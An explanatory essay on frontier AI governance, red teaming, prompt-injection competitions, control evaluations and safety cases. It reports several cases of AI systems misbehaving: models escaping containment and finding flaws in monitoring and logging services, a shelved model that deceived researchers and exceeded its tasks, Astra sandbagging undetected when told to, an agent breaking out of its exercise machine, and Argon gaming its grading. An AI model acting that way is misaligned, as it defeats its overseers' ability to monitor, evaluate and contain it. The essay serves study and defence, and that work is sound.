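An agent can cause harm before release, because it runs programs and uses tools during training and testing. Assessing risk just before release was reasonable when the main danger was a malicious customer, but it would have been too late in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, where the models were in an internal test.

In that incident, a mistaken assessment also removed a safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer bases every safeguard on one estimate of a model's capabilities, an estimate that is too low can weaken several layers at once.

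Use by staff can reveal risks that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures before restoring limited access.

OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In the same document, OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework for these practices.

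### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's immediate response was to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restrict network and tool access, and expand its monitoring.

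OpenAI then gathered more evidence and published it on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that information about those flaws had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used far less text. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

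Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

This evidence is fairly strong because a model cannot fake a working attack. A low score would have been harder to interpret, because OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to do badly in tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. The Preparedness Framework accounts for this by requiring either a test method that overcomes deliberate underperformance or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. As models get better at hiding what they can do, assessors will have to rely more on that upper estimate.

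OpenAI required safeguards against serious harm from attackers using Astra and from Astra's own unauthorised actions. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Sol ran without its normal production safeguards in these tests, so its 56% rate does not describe ordinary use.

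It is hard to say whether these results are good enough. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests. If the safeguards together were allowed to miss only 0.5%, as in the invented example above, the other layers would have to stop about 94% of what the model let through. The test requests are also not a sample of real attacks. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk", but an outsider cannot tell from that phrase what miss rate the company would have considered too high.

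OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The finding had delayed parts of the work and led to stronger safeguards. OpenAI also held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. At launch, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this restriction would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

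It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the published framework contained no safeguards standard for that level. OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra, but some training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that until 1 September it had only failed to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, or that the controls announced in August were the missing standard. Both arguments are reasonable, but they depend on OpenAI interpreting its own rule while a valuable model was delayed.

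### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

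OpenAI based its August decision on Astra on evidence of what the model could do, and released it after strengthening the safeguards. The September decision depended on how the model tended to behave. The High and Critical thresholds measure capability, so they cannot distinguish a dangerous but obedient model from an equally capable one that deceives its testers. OpenAI therefore needed an additional standard for alignment, which GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet.

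This is good evidence that OpenAI's checks can stop a product, even one the company expected to be a major improvement. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI set the right threshold, because the public does not know how much deception the company would have accepted. OpenAI had already trained and tested GPT-6.1 Astra by then, so the decision protected customers but did not remove the risks of developing the model.

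### What the law requires

Several laws now require developers to have or disclose a procedure for assessing risks and deciding whether to proceed. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks and to documenting this for each of their most capable models. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of requirements.

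From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and that requirement begins in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

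These laws are mostly about procedure and disclosure. They largely leave developers to decide where their thresholds should be.

### Should developers set their own thresholds?

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose the tests, judged the results and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. A developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster but loses revenue with every week of delay, so it has a reason to accept more risk than the public would.

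*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 standards are too vague to bind the company. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but according to the essay, the standards barely specify how certain OpenAI must be that they do. The essay also objects that OpenAI could accept good behaviour in tests as evidence of alignment, since a model that misbehaved only rarely might pass.

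OpenAI can also change the rules. In its first framework, it promised that qualified outsiders would audit its evaluations. Under the 2025 version, outside evaluation happens only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. OpenAI also reduced the number of risk levels from four to two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on LessWrong, concedes that the two lower levels had little practical effect but argues that they helped people compare models and see danger approaching. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without them, provided its own remain more protective than the other developer's.

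In August 2026, while Astra was still under assessment, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework. Constantin reports that the company thought the existing version, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. A replacement does not seem to have appeared by early December. Meanwhile, OpenAI has published several accounts of its new practices, so readers have to piece together its current rules from these and the old framework.

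The case for flexibility is that fixed rules can be wrong, especially when capabilities change quickly. The 2025 thresholds did not cover the behaviour that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, so OpenAI had to use its judgement. A strict halt could also stop useful safety work. When OpenAI moved its paused projects to more secure systems in August, it prioritised safety and alignment research. Some of the critics' points have also influenced later practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called for a safety buffer between test results and thresholds, and the Frontier Governance Framework now refers to safety margins but does not specify their size.

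These are good reasons to let a developer tighten its rules quickly, but weaker reasons to let it loosen them on its own. A sensible compromise would let the developer add safeguards at once but require outside approval before it raises a threshold or drops a commitment. Progent applies the same principle to an agent's permissions.

Outsiders also need a way to compare developers. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not pause in August, because it considered the safeguards in its 186-page report sufficient, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Without a shared scale, the public cannot tell whether Anthropic had safer models, had better safeguards or accepted more risk. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

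The audits required in Illinois should help with part of this problem. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the results supported its conclusion, and whether managers overruled their advisers. But an auditor who only checks a company against its own framework cannot object that the framework is too weak, and vague rules are easy to comply with. An annual audit might also have examined OpenAI's decision to release Astra long after customers had the model, because the company went from its first warning about Astra to public release in less than four weeks.

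A government evaluation before release would come early enough to affect the decision. OpenAI supports stronger public institutions for this purpose and planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. Axios reported in August that the US government's review process was voluntary and that its details were not public. Even a compulsory review would miss harm during training unless it also covered the models that developers use internally.

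## Red teaming: attacking agents on purpose

A limit on how many attacks the safeguards may miss is of little use until someone has tried to get past them. The developer can repair any weaknesses a red team finds, but the results are much harder to interpret when the team finds none.

### How an exercise runs

Before a red team attacks the builder's email agent, it agrees with the developer on the scope and the forbidden outcomes. These outcomes might include a client contract reaching an outside address or mail being deleted without the owner's approval. Each should be specific enough to confirm from the logs, because the team and the developer could dispute whether a vague one, such as "the agent behaves badly", had occurred. The scope also lists what the attackers must leave alone, such as real customers' accounts.

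The builder next decides how much access the attackers get. Kim and colleagues sort attackers by what they can reach. An external attacker can only change material that the agent may read, such as an email or a web page. A user-level attacker can write some of the agent's instructions. An internal attacker can reach the agent's memory or the model itself. The builder mainly has to fear external attackers, so she would learn little from a test in which the attackers only chat with the agent.

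The attackers then make their attempts, watch what the agent does and adjust. They have to record the failed attempts too, because nobody can calculate a success rate without them.

The way attacks are scored can greatly change the measured success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which most attacks had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a model judged whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and was judged to hide it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a reported rate of 0.5%, but it was judged to hide the action only about 24% of the time, so it must have carried out the action in roughly 2%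 of attempts. That figure matters too, because sending a builder's contracts to a stranger does harm even if the agent tells the builder.

After the exercise, the developer repairs the weaknesses and the attackers try again. One retest is not enough, because a model may respond differently to the same input. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. If an attack works half the time and the repair did nothing, there is a 50% chance that the attack fails in one retest, but only about a 3% chance that it fails in five in a row. The attackers should also vary the attack, since a repair may block only the exact version they reported.

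### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on *p* when the red team makes *n* attempts and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which all *n* attempts would still fail 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p* this gives *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n*, or about 3/*n*.

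A developer that sees no successful attacks in 300 trials can therefore rule out only success rates above about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, as in the earlier example. To rule out a chance above 5%, the developer would need nearly 6,000 trials with no successes.

The formula can mislead if *p* is an average over very different tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested hijacking attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting files for ransom. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If each task had had a 57% chance of success per attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded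 on all five. But if an attack worked 71% of the time on four tasks and never on the fifth, the average for one attempt would also be about 57%, and the average could not rise above 80% with more attempts.

Success rates differed widely across CAISI's real tasks, though the tasks did not split so neatly. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because the harm differs too. A file theft that rarely succeeds may matter more than a harmless email that the agent sends nearly every time.

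### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

CAISI ran these tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the AgentDojo benchmark. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the benchmark's user tasks and tested them on others they had held back, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they had not been designed for.

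Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so neither figure describes current agents. But as the gap between them illustrates, attackers who adapt to a defence generally do far better than fixed test sets suggest. A low score on a fixed set of attacks shows that the agent resists those attacks, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent would fare against a determined attacker. To let readers judge whether a score of 1% reflects a strong defence or a weak test, a developer should report who attacked, whether they could adapt to the defence, how many attempts they had, and what counted as success.

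### What government testers found

In July 2025, CAISI's experts attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse websites and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says they had early access and kept testing after the release. They found two previously unknown security flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

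At first, CAISI thought that other protections in the product made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its team then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testers who examined only the software might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and those who examined only the model would not have found them. The CAISI team included specialists in both fields and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search for flaws.

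In a longer collaboration with OpenAI, which began in May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models without some of their restrictions, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off individual safeguards so the testers could examine the others separately. The teams met about once a week, and each round of attacks led to repairs and then to further attacks.

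AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it revealed configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without moderation. A test of the classifier alone would have missed these errors, since the material never reached it.

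By the end, AISI could still find *universal jailbreaks*, which get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, but finding them now required sophisticated methods and set off many alerts. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user who set off so many alerts would probably have lost access. In terms of the arithmetic, the repairs had reduced *p*, while monitoring reduced *k*, the number of attempts an attacker could make before being stopped.

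Other measurements also suggest that attacks have become harder but remain possible. AISI reported in its December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find them rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, whereas Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at much lower cost. Even a cost of $14,000 might not deter a criminal group, though it might deter an amateur.

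These results show what a model will help a person do, but not how often an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email. The best public figures on that come from open competitions.

### What open competitions measured

In an open competition, anyone can attack the agents, usually for prize money. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, organised two large ones with support from AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the spring 2025 contest, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the one held late that year.

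| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Agents may have made progress despite the similar success rates, because the two contests used different models, tasks and rules. In the spring contest, participants could attack an agent through the chat or through material it read, and any breach of the agent's rules counted as a success. Automated judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to experts at the two government institutes. In the later contest, participants could attack only through material the agent read, and they normally had to hide the harm from the user.

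Every model in the spring contest failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct attacks 5.7%. These rates are higher than the 3.4% in the table, probably because Zou and colleagues divided the successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten, most models came close to 100%. These figures are high partly because every attack had already worked on some model. They show what an attacker with a good collection could do, but not how often a newcomer's first attempt would succeed.

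In the later contest, participants successfully attacked every model at least once. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards its result, and against Opus in 13 of the 37.

The average for Opus can also mislead. The model faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario if they were spread evenly. If each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in only 13, which suggests that Opus was much weaker in some scenarios than in others, although participants may also have concentrated on the scenarios they found promising. In the 24 scenarios where no attack succeeded, 324 failures each would rule out only success rates above about 0.9%.

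Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants had more information than most real attackers, because they saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they also had to hide the harm, and the average includes attempts by beginners. A skilled attacker with more time could do better. For every model, successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

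Successful attacks often worked on several models. Those that had beaten Opus also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus. This overlap is another reason not to count a second model as a fully independent layer. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. It therefore helps to have many attackers, because one unusual person can find a weakness that hundreds of others miss.

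More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the models in the later contest, scientific knowledge correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31), and the correlation could have been due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that customers use comparative results like these when choosing a model.

Newer models may still resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues tried a collection of successful attacks on Google's models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But nobody had developed those attacks against Gemini 3 Pro, so its advantage could shrink once attackers adapt to it, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

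According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since held five more rounds of the contest between the beginning of 2026 and August. It also started a three-week contest against production agents, meaning models together with the software that surrounds them in real products. This change is useful because results for a model alone leave out monitors, permission limits and confirmation requests. Most models in the 2025 contest also ran without the extended reasoning that users can normally switch on.

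Competitions cost little for the number of weaknesses they find. The two contests paid less than five dollars in prizes per successful attack, although running the contests cost more. Prizes also encourage participants to repeat whatever works, so thousands of successes may represent far fewer distinct weaknesses.

A contest can also show how many people can beat a defence. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had a multi-step defence. The added steps stopped most players, but about 74 still got through, and in a real attack one success would be enough.

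### Automated attackers

An automated attacker can test an agent continuously, and a developer can run it again after every update. Automated attackers used to be much less inventive than skilled people, but current models are capable hackers. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest *cyber range* (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI had built.

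An automated attacker needs a precise goal, and it may pursue that goal in ways the testers did not want. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to find hidden text in an exercise. It tried to break out of the machine hosting the exercise, reasoning that the text might be on the system behind it. People who build such tools told Axios that they had to add rules of engagement. They recommend treating agents like potentially disloyal employees, with limited permissions and a record of all their network activity.

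The tests themselves need containment. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 a configuration error gave its models internet access during tests by Irregular, an outside company, although the models had been told they had none. The name of an invented target also happened to belong to a real website. AISI also had a serious incident, in which agents acted against real people during a cyber test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering the design of its tests.

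OpenAI's largest known use of automated attackers was the containment testing it described in October 2026. Teams of models tried to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries, and pass messages between environments that were supposed to be isolated. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), the models found flaws in almost every remaining service that gave the training systems limited internet connections, as well as weaknesses in logging and monitoring services. The logging and monitoring weaknesses are especially worrying because an attacker who controlled such a service might escape undetected.

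OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and added monitoring. It also worked with the maintainers of three open-source projects, Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby/Docker, to fix flaws in software that many other organisations use. Some findings were less serious because most of the hidden ways to pass messages were slow and hard to use. The agents had explicit instructions to look for weaknesses, and some had source code and technical documents, so the exercise showed what a capable attacker with inside knowledge could do, but not how often a model in training would try it.

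### What a clean result can show

Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, at least under the conditions of the test, but it cannot prove that there are none. For example, OpenAI red-teamed its research environments during a training pause in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A configuration error still caused an isolation failure in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. Tests in October then uncovered many more flaws.

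The August exercise may still have been worthwhile, since it could have led to repairs that prevented other failures, but it did not justify confidence that the environment was secure.

The bound of 3/*n* applies only if the attempts in the test are a fair sample of later attacks. A red team tries only what its members think of, so the sample leaves out attacks that occur only to someone else. Ten thousand failed attempts based on the same few ideas may be weaker evidence of safety than a hundred based on different ones.

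Red teaming mainly tests what attackers can make an agent do. It may miss an agent that misbehaves only rarely, during ordinary work, when nobody is attacking it. Developers need other evidence about that risk, including results from control evaluations, in which evaluators assume that the model itself is uncooperative.

When a red team finds no weaknesses, the result is more informative if the team has a record of finding them. A developer can test the team by planting a known flaw. If the testers miss it, their failure to find others is weak evidence that the system is safe. The effort an attack takes is also informative. AISI's experts eventually succeeded, but they needed hours instead of minutes, which suggests that the safeguards made attacks harder.

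### The dispute over access and independence

Testers find more when they have more access. AISI could see the monitors' reasoning and switch off individual safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledges that AISI found failures that would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to discover. Such findings may overstate the danger from real attacks, but that is a weak reason to restrict testers' access, since real attackers may eventually find the same flaws or obtain inside information.

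A larger problem is that developers control testers' access. OpenAI's agreements with CAISI and AISI are voluntary, and most of the public information about that work in 2025 came from OpenAI. Testers who rely on a company's cooperation may hesitate to criticise it. Those who use only the public product are freer to publish, but they cannot examine internal models or find out which safeguard failed.

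METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what such terms can look like. The investigation concerned the Hugging Face incident and was not a red-team exercise, but it raised the same questions about access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine, and the scope excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. METR accepted no payment, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It published these terms and stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

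Competitions have ties to the developers as well. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on the later Gray Swan contest, which ranked models from all three companies. The organisers reduced the scope for bias by giving the models random names, so participants did not know which one they were attacking. But they published only a small part of the attacks. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and the two government institutes received all of them. Keeping the other attacks private makes them harder to misuse, but it means most outsiders cannot check the rankings.

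Complete independence may be impossible, because only the developer can grant access to an unreleased agent. A law guaranteeing testers access and the right to publish, after a short delay for fixes, would remove some of the pressure on them. Even with such a law, testers would not have the backing that the US Navy's submarine red team had, because that team answered to someone who could order repairs. An AI developer can usually decide for itself what to do with an outsider's findings.

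Publishing the limits of an investigation can improve access even without such a law. METR had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. After METR raised questions about the data and noted in a later draft that the records were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more complete records.

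## Control evaluations and safety cases

In a control evaluation, evaluators treat the agent itself, rather than an outsider, as the attacker and measure how much harm it could do before the safeguards stopped it.

When Google DeepMind plans safeguards for its internal agents, it treats an untrusted agent as a possible *insider threat*, like a rogue employee who already has access to the office. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) compare these safeguards to a driving lesson in a car with dual controls, where the instructor trusts the student but can still brake.

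This assumption is useful because nobody can yet verify a model's intentions, whereas evaluators can test a safeguard. The company does not base it on evidence that its agents are hostile. When its researchers used a monitor to review a million coding tasks, most of the flagged events came from agents that had misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it. Safeguards that stop a deliberate saboteur should also stop many careless agents, which do not hide what they are doing. These safeguards may still miss an honest mistake that looks like good work.

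### What evaluators measure

Evaluators run drills in an isolated setting where a model plays the saboteur, and they count how often the safeguards prevent the harm. Shah and Flynn name three quantities that affect the result: coverage (the share of the agents' activity that is monitored), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour that the monitor catches) and time to response.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor covers 95% of an agent's activity and detects 90% of the harmful actions in that activity, and that the response comes in time for 80% of the detected actions. These rates multiply, as they do in OpenAI's monitoring chain, so the safeguards prevent 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, of the harm.

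The evaluators also count false alarms. If agents perform 10,000 harmless tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, people would have to investigate 100 false alerts a day and may tire of them, as they do of approval requests. But an alert can be correct even when the agent meant no harm. Google used what it learned from the million tasks to build a live monitor that checks its Gemini Spark agent for problems such as unintended deletion of data.

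The third measure is how useful the agent remains. Evaluators can give it ordinary tasks with and without the safeguards and compare how many it completes. A developer should report all three results for the same settings, because a more sensitive monitor usually prevents more harm but also interrupts more legitimate work.

### How the result affects a release

A control evaluation can help a developer decide whether to release an agent and what it may do. Shah and Flynn accept delayed review for low-risk actions that people can reverse, but want the software to block the most dangerous actions before they happen. Preventing 68% of harm might be acceptable for an agent that edits a copy of a program, but not for one that controls payments. Google's plan sets four levels of detection based on how well a model could evade monitoring, and three levels of prevention and response based on how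 much harm the model could do.

The developer has to repeat the control evaluation for the next model, because a more capable one might defeat the same safeguards. A good score is also weak evidence of safety if the model used to simulate sabotage was less capable than the agent that the safeguards have to contain.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers control measures separately from its assessment of the model's alignment. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The separation is useful because the sabotage tests are evidence about whether Argon would try to cause harm, but do not show whether Google's safeguards would stop it.

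The clean result is encouraging, but a model might also pass such a test because it recognised that it was being tested. The attempts to game the grading are a reason for caution because they happened in training, where the model's score was at stake. Reading the model's reasoning may not resolve this doubt. In a Google training run that accidentally penalised written reasoning about shortcuts, the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention more than tripled.

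### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, the developer combines evidence from drills, alignment tests and red-team reports into an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They became more common after a series of industrial accidents, because critics thought that companies could follow every design rule without properly examining how their own system might fail.

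Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- The *objective* defines what "safe enough" means.
- The *argument* is a set of claims that together imply that the system meets the objective.
- The *evidence* supports the claims.
- The *scope* describes the system, its safeguards and the use for which the argument holds.

In their example, the developer must show that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. Nobody could show this by observation alone, since ruling out a higher rate would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. The developer instead argues that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event, and supports this with expert opinion, capability tests and a report from outside red-teamers. The case allows for a year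 of expected improvement in tools and prompting, after which the developer has to write a new one.

Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer must also show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why following it makes the risk acceptable. Outsiders lacked that explanation when OpenAI released Astra.

### A small safety case for a coding agent

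Suppose the invoicing company from the earlier example wants its engineers to use a coding agent. The scope is limited to one version of the model, which only fixes bugs and works in a sandbox containing a copy of the code. The company expects 20,000 tasks over six months. The figures in this example are invented.

The top claim is that, on average, fewer than 0.1 harmful changes will reach customers in that time. Three claims support it:

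| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the live program or customers' data | A list of its permissions, and testers' failed attempts to connect from the sandbox | The code it writes will later run with access to both |
| The monitor stops 98% of harmful changes | A control evaluation in which 6 of 300 harmful changes got through | The agent's own harmful changes may be harder to spot |
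| The agent proposes a harmful change in 2 of every 10,000 tasks | The monitor's findings in 10,000 earlier tasks | The monitor may have missed some |

If all three claims are true, the agent will propose about four harmful changes in 20,000 tasks. The monitor will miss 2% of them, so an average of 0.08 will reach customers, which is just within the limit.

The third claim is the weakest because the company relies on the same monitor to count harmful changes and to stop them. Suppose the monitor misses half of the agent's harmful changes. The two it found would then be half of the real number, so the company should expect eight harmful changes over the six months. Four of them would reach customers, 50 times as many as the company calculated. This flaw would undermine two claims at once, just as a common-cause failure disables several layers of defence.

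Engineers could check a random sample of tasks without using the monitor, but they would need to read thousands to find such rare events. It might take less work to forbid the agent from changing any code that handles logins or payments. This would strengthen the company's safety case but limit what the agent can do.

### Three arguments, and what capability does to them

Buhl and colleagues distinguish three ways to argue that a model will not cause a given harm:

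1. The model is not capable of it.
2. The safeguards would stop it.
3. The model would not try.

The invoicing company cannot use the first argument, because any agent that can fix a date bug can also introduce a harmful one. It uses the second argument to support its first two claims and the third argument to support its last claim.

Developers lose the first argument as models become more capable. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could still base safety cases for the models of the time on it. By September 2026, OpenAI could no longer do so for cyberattacks, because Astra had met the Critical threshold. Google can still make a version of the argument about the acceleration of AI research. It found that Argon did not significantly speed up this research end to end, although AI was automating parts of the work. A model may deliberately do badly in tests, as Astra could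 when told to, so a developer who claims that a model is incapable may also be relying on its cooperation.

The second argument weakens as agents become more capable, but it does not necessarily fail. Withholding the password to a customer database still restricts a more capable agent, although that agent may be better at finding another way in. Monitoring is more vulnerable to gains in capability. Shah and Flynn expect that reading a model's reasoning will eventually not be enough, and that developers will need to analyse its behaviour and perhaps its internal workings.

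The third argument can remain true at any level of capability, but it becomes harder to support as capability grows. In its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relied partly on continuity with earlier models, which is weaker evidence after a large jump in capability. The report still resembles a safety case in that it examines nine specific routes to harm, including sabotage of decisions within major governments, and ends by stating the scope of its conclusions.

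Outside tests can add evidence for the third argument. AISI simulated safety research inside an AI company to test whether four Claude models, including early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage the research they were helping with. This task is a good choice because a model that sabotaged safety research could make later models less safe in ways that would be hard to detect.

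### OpenAI's guidelines for training

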